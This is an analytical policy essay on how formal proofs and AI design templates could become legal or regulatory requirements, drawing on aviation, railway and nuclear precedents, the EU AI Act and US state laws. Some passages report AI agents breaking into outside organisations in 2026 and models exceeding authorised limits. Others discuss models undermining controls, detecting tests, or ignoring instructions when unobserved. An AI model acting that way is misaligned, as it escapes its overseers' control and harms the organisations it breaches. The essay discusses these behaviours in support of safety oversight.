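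The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) may be best placed to start this. Russell chaired the steering committee that set it up in 2024, and it has more than 2,000 members. According to CDAC Network, an affiliated humanitarian organisation, IASEAI wants to advance the technical foundations of provably safe AI and secure enforceable rules. CDAC mentions a working group on people's right to know when AI affects decisions about them, but no work on a design standard. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell IASEAI AMA*, an unofficial summary of a webinar with Russell, lists red lines among the association's priorities for 2026, with developers having to prove compliance before deployment. This requirement would create demand for a template but wouldn't specify its contents.

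### Large networks, small modules

A template works best when a system has separate parts with clear jobs. In 2022, Russell predicted that over the coming decade developers would rely less on single large networks and return to modular systems built on logic and probability, with deep learning mainly processing raw data from cameras and other sensors. His reasons included deep learning's poor performance in unfamiliar situations and the possibility that it would cause flagship projects such as self-driving cars to fail.

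So far the industry has gone the other way, building its leading systems around very large trained networks, which have improved far more than he expected. Casper and Mindermann say that revenue from frontier models has grown by more than 400% in a year, and that investment in AI in 2026 will exceed the GDP of one of the world's 30 largest economies. Companies won't readily abandon a method that earns this much for one that nobody has shown to work as well.

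Russell's decade isn't over, and developers have added modules around the networks. An AI agent typically combines a language model with tools, a memory, filters and limits on what it can access. Tegmark and colleagues note that guarantees can cover some of a system's modules without covering them all, which leaves less for people to control actively. They also say that researchers have done little experimental work on how controllable different modular systems are. More experiments would help show which arrangement of modules deserves to become a template.

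### Disagreement about danger and about proof

Researchers who disagree about the danger will disagree about how much a guarantee is worth. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences or journals. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Many of the others would presumably see little reason to delay a product for years to rule it out.

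Evidence may narrow this gap. In 2025, Tegmark and colleagues reported broad agreement that existing systems were not capable enough to escape human control, but wide disagreement among experts about the next several years. A year later, Casper and Mindermann wrote that systems' ability and tendency to undermine controls had become a major practical problem for safety testing. Researchers who disagree about extinction can already agree that an assistant shouldn't empty someone's bank account, which is another reason to start with templates for narrow products.

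Researchers also use words such as "guarantee" and "verification" differently. The glossary in the Singapore Consensus defines verification as giving "qualitative or quantitative justifications or guarantees" that a system meets its specification. Both a mathematical proof and a report from experts who tried and failed to make the system misbehave would count. This broad definition helped people with different methods work on one document, but in a law it would let a company choose the weaker kind of evidence. A useful agreement would have to specify which properties need a proof, which need only tests, and how much testing is enough.

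Disagreement about values is a further obstacle, but a template that only prevents listed harms can avoid much of it.

### Why companies may want a rule but not act alone

A company that spends time on a proof may lose customers to a company that doesn't. A simple example shows how this can happen even when both would be better off if they both did the work. Suppose two companies share a market worth £100 million. A proof costs £10 million. If only one company skips it, that company launches first and gets £70 million of the market. Each company without a proof has a 20% chance of a serious failure, which costs both companies £60 million each because customers stop trusting the product. Their expected profits in millions of pounds are:

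| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Both prove | 40 | 40 |
| Only the second proves | 58 | 8 |
| Neither proves | 26 | 26 |

Each company does better by skipping the proof, whatever the other does. If the other company does the proof, skipping it yields 58 instead of 40, and if the other company skips it, 26 instead of 8. Yet both would prefer a rule requiring the proof, because each gets 40 when both do it and only 26 when both skip it.

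The result depends on how much a failure costs each company. Both companies gain from a common rule when that cost is above £25 million, but neither will do the proof alone unless it is above £150 million. In the example, Russell's argument that one failure can hurt a whole industry gives companies a reason to support a law, but not to adopt a template voluntarily. AI-written proofs would reduce the £10 million cost but help less with the sales lost through delay.

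Real companies seem to respond to this kind of pressure. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). It said it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The International AI Safety Report also found that companies' economic incentives hinder transparency, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. Casper and Mindermann think that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives to use them.

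### The risk of choosing too early

A standard can keep a bad design in use. In 2006, NIST published a standard that included a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. The next year, two researchers showed that whoever had chosen its constants might be able to predict its output and so break encryption that relied on it. NIST didn't withdraw the generator until 2014. An AI design template from 2017 might have assumed a reinforcement learning agent with one explicit reward, which would have fitted today's language models poorly.

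Standards can also protect large companies from smaller rivals. If certification costs £5 million, a company with £5 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue on it, while one with £10 million spends half. Free reference code and a free proof checker would reduce this difference. Letting vendors propose new templates, as Russell suggests, would help with both problems, provided the people judging the proposals don't work for companies that sell the old design. An expiry date on each template would also force the committee to reconsider it even if nobody had proposed a replacement.

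### What happened after the failures of 2026

Russell's claim about failures was tested in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

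OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, OpenAI shelved the public release of a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

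The companies also called for rules. OpenAI did so on 9 September, according to Reuters's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. He committed Anthropic to the first, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. AI companies had been reluctant to support binding rules in 2025, when about 200 prominent people called for international red lines, according to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*.

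Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, however, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). The accord that six companies signed at the White House in late September is voluntary.

These events partly support Russell. After serious failures, two leading companies asked for stricter rules, and Amodei also asked for coordination with competitors, which fits the example of the two companies. But the failures don't seem to have caused the commercial damage that Russell thought would drive the change. At the end of September, OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March, according to Reuters in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports*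 (2026). If investors and customers forgive failures this easily, companies may lose interest in strict rules once public attention moves on.

None of Amodei's three proposals requires a proof or a common design, so a company could adopt them all without changing how it builds its systems. Calls for regulation have also come before researchers have a template to offer. A legislature that acted today would have to rely on red lines, as Russell now suggests, and leave room for a template later.

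## How could a regulator turn a design template into a legal requirement?

A regulator would usually do better to set a broad duty and accept the design template as one way of meeting it than to make every developer use the template. Developers who followed the template would know in advance what evidence the regulator wanted, and those with a better design could still argue for it. Aviation regulators already treat formal proofs about software in much the same way, although it took them nearly twenty years to adopt this approach.

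### Four ways to write the rule

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a company's work that they target. A rule can prescribe the technology a company uses, limit the results, or require a planning process. A fourth option is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The table applies all four to the bill-paying assistant described earlier, which can reach a household's bank account only through a small verified gate.

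| Form of rule | What the law might require | What the developer has to show | What the regulator has to be able to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed design | A gate that caps unapproved payments at £300 in any 30 days | The product contains a correct gate | Whether this design suits every product the rule covers |
| Performance limit | No more than 5% of households suffer a wrong unapproved payment in a year | Results stay within the limit | How often payments really go wrong |
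| Management process | A written plan for finding, controlling and monitoring the ways payments could go wrong | It has a plan and follows it | Whether the plan is any good and whether staff follow it |
| Safety case | A convincing argument that the assistant is safe enough for household use | The argument is sound and the evidence supports it | Whether the argument has gaps |

Prescribing a design requires the least of the developer, because the regulator has already vouched for it. If the regulator chose badly, companies can comply and still cause harm. Suppose a fraudster finds a way to add charges to people's phone bills. The gate still pays the phone company because the company is on the household's list, and the developer has broken no rule. Coglianese and Lazer also warn that requiring a technology removes the incentive to look for a better or cheaper one. They think such rules work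 best where companies have similar operations and the technology changes slowly.

A performance limit lets the company choose its method, so it depends on how well the regulator can measure results. According to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Volkswagen's diesel cars apparently detected when they were connected to laboratory test equipment, and on the road they emitted up to 40 times as much pollution as people had assumed from the legal limits. Regulators found out only because a small non-profit had paid a university researcher to test two cars on the road. Makers of heavy diesel engines had already agreed in 1998 to pay $83 million to settle a similar dispute, according to Coglianese and Nash in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*.

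A product can also pass an honest test and still be dangerous. The first American airbag standard used crash-test dummies the size of an average man, and airbags that met it killed children and smaller adults in otherwise minor accidents. AI regulators face both problems, since some models can detect when they are being tested and no set of tests covers every kind of user.

Management rules suit industries where results are hard to measure and companies differ too much for a single design. In 1996, the US Department of Agriculture told meat and poultry processors to identify the points in production where they could control contamination, set a limit for each point, and monitor it. The companies choose their own limits without needing prior approval, but inspectors can read their records and take samples. Such a rule fails most obviously when a company writes a good plan and ignores it. A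 Massachusetts law even allows this, since it requires companies to plan how to use less of certain toxic chemicals but doesn't require them to carry out the plan.

A safety case puts the heaviest burden on the developer, because the regulator assumes the system is unsafe until the developer's argument shows otherwise. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), industries such as energy and petrochemicals adopted safety cases after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics said following design rules did not encourage companies to assess safety thoroughly. A safety case fails when reviewers accept a persuasive but flawed argument. Critics say this happens easily and gives false assurance. Practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but there is little empirical evidence either way.

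A design template would make safety cases faster to review, because it supplies the general argument and each developer adds evidence about its own product. Suppose a regulator needs 60 working days to review a safety case written from scratch. If it spends 200 days examining a template and then 10 days on each product, it saves time from the fifth product onwards. For 50 products, it needs 700 days instead of 3,000. However, a mistake in the template would affect all 50 products.

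### Specific rules for narrow products

The best form of rule depends on how much the regulator knows. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments first require developers of the most capable AI systems to follow high-level principles, such as that systems should be safe and secure. Regulators and outside experts would closely oversee how companies apply these principles, and the rules would probably become more specific over time. Schuett and colleagues assume that the risks are poorly understood, that many safety practices are new, and that developers can cope with legal uncertainty. Where these assumptions don't hold, they think more detailed rules might be better.

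Russell dismissed this kind of rule as too vague. Close oversight partly addresses his objection, because an expert reviewer can tell a company that its precautions are inadequate even without a general definition of adequacy. But this works only if the regulator has enough experts, and Schuett and colleagues say governments urgently need to build this capacity.

For a payments assistant, most of the reasons for starting with principles don't apply. Engineers know how to build and verify a gate. Hundreds of small firms might sell such assistants, so a regulator could not review a long, original argument from each. Buhl and colleagues favour safety cases when experts have little confidence in any precise rule and the law covers only a few developers who can afford the cost. Those conditions fit the companies building the largest models much better than they fit a ten-person firm selling a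 bill-paying app.

### Affirmative safety

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version of the safety case for AI systems that could endanger whole societies. The regulator would list categories of risk and set the highest acceptable probability for each. Developers would then have to show that their activities keep each risk below that level, and a lack of evidence of danger would not be enough.

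As illustrations, Wasil and colleagues suggest limits of 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and for widespread loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. They don't give a period for these limits or say whether the biological weapons limit applies to one model or to everything a company does. A law would have to settle both points. If a company releases a model every month, a limit of 1 in 100,000 per model is much looser than the same limit per year.

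Developers could support their case with evidence about a system's behaviour, its internal workings and how they trained it. For evidence about internal workings, testers might assemble 100 models that behave identically on certain inputs, including some trained to ignore instructions when they infer that nobody is paying attention. The developer would have to identify those models by examining the networks' internals. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues knew of no findings from mechanistic interpretability that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. Wasil and colleagues would also ask for evidence about the company, including how well it protects its models from theft, how staff treat safety concerns and whether it could respond quickly to an emergency.

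The proposal has a separate provision for systems that are safe by design. Regulators could require formal verification that a powerful system will behave safely within provable limits on its capabilities. Wasil and colleagues think that if researchers found a way to build powerful systems with such guarantees, governments might have to forbid all other methods above a certain level of capability. They expect the safe method to take more time or money than ordinary deep learning, so without a law, companies would have a reason to avoid it.

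For the most dangerous systems, this provision would in effect replace the safety case with a prescribed design, with the usual risk that the regulator picks the wrong one. It would also do nothing until such a design exists. A legislature that wanted to include it now should specify what would trigger it, such as independent teams having checked the proofs, tested the assumptions and built a useful system. Otherwise, a company with a weak proof might successfully lobby the government to outlaw its competitors.

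### How a voluntary template gains legal force

Governments have several ways to attach legal consequences to a voluntary standard. The simplest is to name the standard in a law or in official guidance. For example, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, recognises a set of industry documents on aircraft software, including one on formal methods, in its guidance *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*. Drafters must choose between citing a specific edition, which will become obsolete, and citing the latest edition, which lets a private committee change what the law requires.

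EU product law also uses a presumption of conformity. If a product follows a harmonised standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements covered by the standard. An authority that disagrees has to show why. Companies can also demonstrate compliance without following the standard. For an AI template, the presumption should cover only what the proof and the evidence for its assumptions support. For example, proving that a payment gate works correctly does not show that the assistant handles personal data lawfully.

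Licensing lets a regulator check a system before it can cause harm. Buhl and colleagues note that operators of nuclear plants, petrochemical installations and railways often need a regulator to approve their safety case before they can get a licence. The law could also require a licence for payments assistants, with a faster route for developers who use the template. Licensing gives the regulator the most control, but it delays useful products as well as dangerous ones.

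Governments can also require a template as customers. The UK Ministry of Defence requires safety cases for all the equipment it acquires. A health service or tax office could likewise buy only AI agents that follow a template, often without a new statute. Banks could set the same condition for any assistant that connects to their customers' accounts. These conditions affect only suppliers who want the contract or the connection, but nearly every supplier of payment assistants would have to meet the banks' condition, because an assistant can't make payments if no bank will deal with it.

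Finally, the law could protect developers who follow the template from some claims for damages. This would reward adoption without forcing it, but if the template proved faulty, households would bear losses that the developer would otherwise have paid for. The protection should therefore lapse if the developer knew, or should have known, that one of the template's assumptions was false. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could also examine a developer's safety case after an accident to assess whether the developer had been negligent.

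### Formal proof in aviation

Aircraft software offers the best-documented precedent for accepting proofs as evidence. Its main standard, DO-178, lists objectives that developers must meet when they write and check software. The standard leads to a great deal of testing, and projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development, according to *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013). A supplement called DO-333, issued in late 2011, allows formal proofs to replace some of the tests.

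Airbus had already begun to replace tests of individual functions with proofs for parts of the critical software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. For each function, an engineer writes a contract in logic that states what must be true of the inputs and what will then be true of the outputs. The same engineer or another writes the code, and a tool tries to prove that the code meets the contract. Airbus still tests how the parts work together, including their timing and interaction with the hardware. Engineers also check that the compiler hasn't changed the property they proved, and they search by hand for code that can never run. Moy and Ledinot report that even with this extra work, the proofs took less effort overall than the tests they replaced, mainly because engineers can easily rerun them when the software changes.

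Dassault tried to prove that a few hundred conditions would hold in the flight control software of its Falcon business jets, even when the inputs were abnormal. It worked on units averaging about 50,000 lines of code. Engineers had previously argued this by hand, which took about a person-month for every release. Setting up the automated proof also took about a person-month, so Dassault saved nothing on the first release but roughly a person-month on each later one. These figures come from employees of the companies that used or sold the tools, and concern small contracts within larger programs.

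By 2013, nobody had attributed a death to aircraft software failing to implement its requirements since the aviation standard's previous edition came out in 1992. This safety record is mostly evidence for testing, because regulators rarely gave credit for proofs in those years. It also excludes deaths caused by faulty requirements. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after flight control software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor. The software did what its designers had specified, so a proof that the code met its requirements would not have prevented either crash.

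DO-333 deals with part of this problem. When developers use proofs instead of tests, they must show that their requirements specify an output for every possible input. They must also justify every assumption behind the proof, such as the range of values a sensor can produce. But a complete set of requirements can still be wrong. In *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, Brown, Delseny and colleagues expected testing of the finished program to remain mandatory.

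### Computer security and railways

The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products, has seven standard levels of assurance. At the highest, EAL7, the developer has to supply a formal model of the product's security policy and a formal high-level design. Independent evaluators still test the product and try to break into it. The proof of seL4 goes further by covering the code itself, which the scheme doesn't require. Few products have reached EAL7, and some of those are data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. That is about as simple as a security specification can be. With so few certified products, we can't tell whether EAL7 prevents more breaches than the lower levels.

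Railway engineers have used proof on a larger scale. For the driverless line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998, they developed the safety-critical software with the B method, in which engineers write a specification and turn it into code step by step, proving each step correct. The proofs replaced tests of the individual software units. The builders still tested the whole system and reported that these tests found no errors in the proved software. This is encouraging, although they were reporting on their own work. Trains on a closed track also have a safe state, since the computer can usually stop the train when something is uncertain.

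### Who sets the risk limit?

Engineers can estimate what level of risk a design achieves, but they have no special authority to decide what level other people should accept. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to decide this by deliberation. They mention that the answer could take the form of a societal risk curve, which sets a maximum yearly frequency for harms of each size. For payments assistants, a legislature might tolerate a £1 million loss across the country once a year but a £1 billion loss only once in 10,000 years.

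A regulator can also derive a limit from risks that people already face. Wasil and colleagues report that the US nuclear regulator wants the risk of death from reactor accidents to stay below 0.1% of certain other risks to the population. If a person's yearly chance of dying in other accidents were 5 in 10,000, reactors could add at most 5 in 10 million. Designers must also show that they expect damage to a reactor's core less than once in 10,000 years. This second limit is more practical because engineers can model a reactor core more reliably than they can predict deaths from an accident.

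Even if every product meets its own risk limit, the total risk can be large. If 100 reactors all just met the core damage limit, the country could expect one damaged core per century. In a sample safety case, Buhl and colleagues use a limit of 1 in 10 million per year on the chance that an AI system causes an event that kills at least 1,000 people. With 200 such systems in use, the total could reach 1 in 50,000 per year. The regulator should therefore set a limit on the total risk first and then divide it among the products it expects to license.

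Whatever the limit, the regulator has to add the chance that the proof's assumptions fail to the risk stated in the proof. Suppose the law allows a warehouse robot to cause a serious collision in at most 10 of every million shifts, and the developer has proved that the rate is at most 1 in a million if its assumptions hold. The assumptions can then fail in at most 9 of every million shifts, and showing this with 95% confidence would take about 333,000 shifts in which they never failed.

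A reliable emergency stop makes the task much easier. If it prevents 99% of the collisions that would otherwise follow a failed assumption, the assumptions can fail in 900 shifts per million, and about 3,300 shifts would be enough. The developer would also need around 300 trials in which engineers deliberately broke an assumption and the stop worked every time. Those staged failures would have to resemble real ones.

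The limits in *Affirmative safety* would be hard to apply for the same reason. To prove that a chatbot keeps the risk from biological weapons below 1 in 100,000, a developer would need well-supported assumptions about terrorists, laboratories and governments. For such risks, a regulator would do better to limit something that is closer to the system and that engineers can measure, as the nuclear regulator does with core damage. It could, for example, limit how often the system gives detailed help with a listed pathogen when testers run a standard set of attacks on it.

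### Leaving room for a better design

Critics say that prescribed designs block better ones. Regulators usually respond by letting companies use any alternative that is at least as safe, but experience in aviation suggests that permission alone achieves little.

The 1992 edition of the aviation standard mentioned formal methods as a possible alternative. Joyce (2011) recounts in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* that the applicant carried the whole burden of convincing the authorities. Users complained that there were no objective criteria for judging a project that used formal methods. Airbus got credit for proofs on the A380, but apparently with some difficulty, and a small supplier would have had less time and money to argue its case. An industry committee began revising the standard in 2005 and issued DO-333 in December 2011.

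Even then, questions remained about what to accept as evidence. Like the world models described earlier, a formal model of software may leave out details only if it still allows for everything that can happen. Suppose a model of a power switch has "on" and "off" commands but omits a third input that can turn the power on. An engineer could prove from this model that the power stays off until someone gives the "on" command, which is false of the real switch. Joyce wrote that it wasn't entirely clear how an applicant should show that a model avoids such errors. In 2012, NASA commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to work through examples for applicants and regulators, which it published as *DO-333 Case Studies*.

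A regulator can also be too willing to accept alternatives. New Zealand let builders choose their own methods as long as buildings performed adequately, which contributed to a crisis of leaky and mouldy buildings, as many as nearly 90,000 of them, according to The Regulatory Review. Damp in a wall can take years to show, so the regulator may learn too late that an alternative was worse.

An AI law could reduce both problems by defining in advance what counts as an equivalent design. A developer who wanted to replace the payment gate would have to prove the same £300 limit, support each new assumption with evidence at least as strong as the template requires, and show that the design withstands the same attacks by independent testers. The regulator would have to decide by a fixed date and publish its reasons, so that a small company could rely on an argument the regulator had already accepted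 from a large one. It could first approve a new design for a few thousand households and extend the approval as evidence came in. Some good designs would still fail this test because they offer a different kind of guarantee, such as lower average losses without a fixed cap. For those, the regulator would need a full safety case and would have to decide whether the cap or the lower average protects households better.

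## Could formal evidence satisfy the laws and company commitments that exist now?

A mathematical proof could help a developer comply with several current AI laws, but it would rarely be enough by itself. None of the main laws gives proofs special credit or sets a numerical limit on the probability of harm. The EU's AI Act contains a few design requirements that engineers could turn into provable properties, whereas American state laws and company policies mostly concern how developers assess risks and what they disclose.

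### What the EU AI Act requires of a system

The Act's most detailed rules apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems with listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, and safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. An assistant that pays household bills probably falls outside both groups, unless it also assesses people's creditworthiness. The rules may therefore not cover the kind of product for which researchers could write a template soonest.

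Article 9 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to manage its risks for as long as it is in use. The provider has to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, and judge the remaining risk acceptable. It must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The Act sets no thresholds, so the provider chooses them to suit the system's purpose.

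Because testing is compulsory, a proof can't replace it, but it can change what the provider needs to test. For example, the provider of an AI system that controls lift doors might decide that the doors may open between floors at most once in 10 million trips. To show this by testing alone, at 95% confidence, it would need about 30 million trips without a failure.

Alternatively, the provider could add a small program that keeps the doors shut unless two sensors both report that the lift is at a floor, and prove that the AI can't override it. If the hardware works, the doors can then open between floors only when both sensors are wrong at once. If each sensor is wrong on at most one trip in 10,000, and they fail independently, the chance that both are wrong on the same trip is at most one in 100 million. Showing that one sensor is that reliable takes only about 30,000 trips. The weak point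 is the assumption of independence, which the provider would also have to test, because a power surge could affect both sensors.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, again without figures. The threats it mentions include adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model go wrong. The robustness proofs described earlier address this threat for tiny changes to a given picture. ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, explains how to use formal methods to assess neural networks' robustness. A provider could put such proofs in its technical documentation, which must explain the main design choices and the assumptions behind them. Whoever assessed the system would still have to decide whether the proofs covered large enough changes and enough pictures.

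Article 14, on human oversight, comes closest to a design template. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions in policing and border control. Engineers could enforce this rule with an approval gate and prove that the software never releases a match without two recorded confirmations, but they couldn't prove that either person had looked carefully at the pictures.

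For most of the listed uses, providers assess their own systems before selling them. Independent bodies assess some biometric systems and many AI components of regulated products. A proof that outsiders can check would be most useful where providers assess themselves, because otherwise the product might go on sale before anyone outside the company has examined the evidence.

### The missing European standards

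Article 40 gives systems that meet harmonised standards the presumption of conformity described earlier, so the wording of those standards will largely determine what evidence companies produce. The Commission requested the standards from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

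The first standard, EN 18286, appeared in October 2026. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that companies that follow it are presumed to comply with Article 17, which covers quality management systems, because the Commission has cited the standard in the Official Journal. Companies cannot yet get a similar presumption that their products are accurate or robust.

The standards that matter more for formal evidence are still drafts. The draft on risk management, prEN 18228, was open for public comment in Germany until 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). Another draft, on logging, transparency and human oversight, is planned for publication on 30 May 2027, according to CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026). The second part, prEN 18229-2, covers accuracy and robustness and would be the natural place for rules on proofs about neural networks.

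Experts in formal methods may find it hard to influence the first editions of these standards. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a draft could skip the final vote if the consultation went well. In that case, the committee will address consultation comments only in the next version, which it will start preparing immediately after publication. Outsiders also struggle to see how the committee works. In November 2026, the EU Ombudswoman asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

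The EU has postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were late. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready. If a standard is late again, providers will have to show compliance without it, and the Act requires them to describe the solutions they used instead. A template with its proof could form part of that description, but the provider would have to defend it without a presumption of conformity.

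### General-purpose models and banned images

General-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, come under separate rules. The Commission hasn't requested harmonised standards for them and instead points companies to a voluntary code of practice. European Parliament Research notes that following the code doesn't give a presumption of conformity.

Developers of the most capable models who sign the code set their own criteria for acceptable risk and evaluate their models against them. They then explain to the Commission's AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable and under which conditions that explanation would no longer hold. These conditions serve much the same purpose as the assumptions in a template, so a developer could include a proof without any change to the code. For instance, the proof might show that a model can reach the internet only through a monitored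 channel. This would support one step in the explanation, but the developer would still need tests to show what the model could do through that channel.

The code also requires developers to assign four internal roles, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists as risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Assurance staff would be the obvious people to check a proof and its assumptions, but a company could fill all four roles without producing any proofs.

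The closest thing in EU law to Russell's red lines is a ban, in effect since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a provider can break the ban without intending its system for this purpose, if the system's design makes such images a foreseeable and reproducible result and its safeguards don't reliably prevent them. Acceptable safeguards must demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely.

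Engineers could prove that every image passes through a filter before the user sees it, but not that the filter recognises every banned image, because nobody can define a banned image in terms of pixels. If users tried to generate banned images 10,000 times a month and the filter missed one in 1,000, about ten would get through. The law doesn't specify how many would be too many. A provider could offer a much stronger guarantee for a program that only assembles pictures from a fixed library that people have checked, but few customers would accept that in place of an image generator.

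### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the most extensive duties. They must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents.

This law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It doesn't set a maximum probability for such harm, and developers choose their own thresholds for assessing the risk.

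New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows a similar approach. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped that ban. If the ban had survived, courts might have had to decide whether a proof made a risk reasonable.

The state measures differ mainly in who checks the developer:

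| Measure | What it requires or proposes | Who checks | Where a proof could count |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A published safety framework and incident reports | The state attorney general | As evidence the developer chooses to cite |
| New York RAISE Act | A published safety framework and incident reports | A new state office and the attorney general | As evidence the developer chooses to cite |
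| Illinois SB 315 | Independent audits from 2028 | Outside auditors | Auditors could run the proof checker themselves |
| California SB 813, 2025 version | Certification, with some protection against claims for damages | Private bodies that the state approves | A body could make a template a condition of certification |
| California AB 1405, 2025 version | Enrolment of AI auditors and rules on their independence | A state agency | Indirectly, through who may audit a proof |

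SB 813 would suit a design template best. A certifying body could specify the payment gate, its assumptions and the tests it needs. Developers would have a reason to use it because certification would help them in court. But if they could choose between several certifying bodies, they might choose the most lenient, so the state would have to set a minimum standard for the evidence.

These laws contain no design requirements partly because they grew out of existing company policies, which, like the laws, mostly deal with tests and procedures. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes those policies as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

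Congress may override part of this state legislation. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, also applies above 10²⁶ operations. The original version would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In November, one of the bill's two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, published an outline of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand. It would also require audits where AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A state requirement for a particular design isn't obviously in any of the original bill's three areas, so it might survive under either version.

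### The White House accord

In September 2026, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for oversight. The companies will also meet to agree on standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't specify a testing method or create a common government-appointed auditor.

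One promise is specific enough to support a proof. Companies must ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the accord text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. A company could place each test environment behind a small program that controls every connection to the outside, and prove that the program allows only approved connections.

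Such a proof would be particularly useful after the break-ins of 2026, because it would hold however clever the model inside was, provided that the environment had no other exit and nobody had approved a dangerous connection by mistake. An auditor could check the proof in minutes but would need much longer to confirm those conditions by inspecting the cables, accounts and settings. The accord would allow this approach, but it would also let the company skip the proof and rely on ordinary tests.

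### Standards for the organisation or for the system

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies to organisations rather than individual AI systems. To be certified, a company has to define responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, and keep improving how it manages them. Under one of the standard's controls, the company should also define how it verifies and validates those systems. It could choose formal proof or a short series of tests and get a certificate either way. Two companies with the same certificate may therefore offer very different guarantees about their products.

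The AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST is voluntary and also concerned mainly with process. It divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk, but some of the outcomes it describes concern the system itself. Under "measure", developers should demonstrate that a system is safe, that its remaining risk is within their tolerance and that it can fail safely. A proof about a speed limiter or a payment gate would fit well here. NIST lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance, so the same proof could be enough for one company and too weak for another.

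### What the companies have promised

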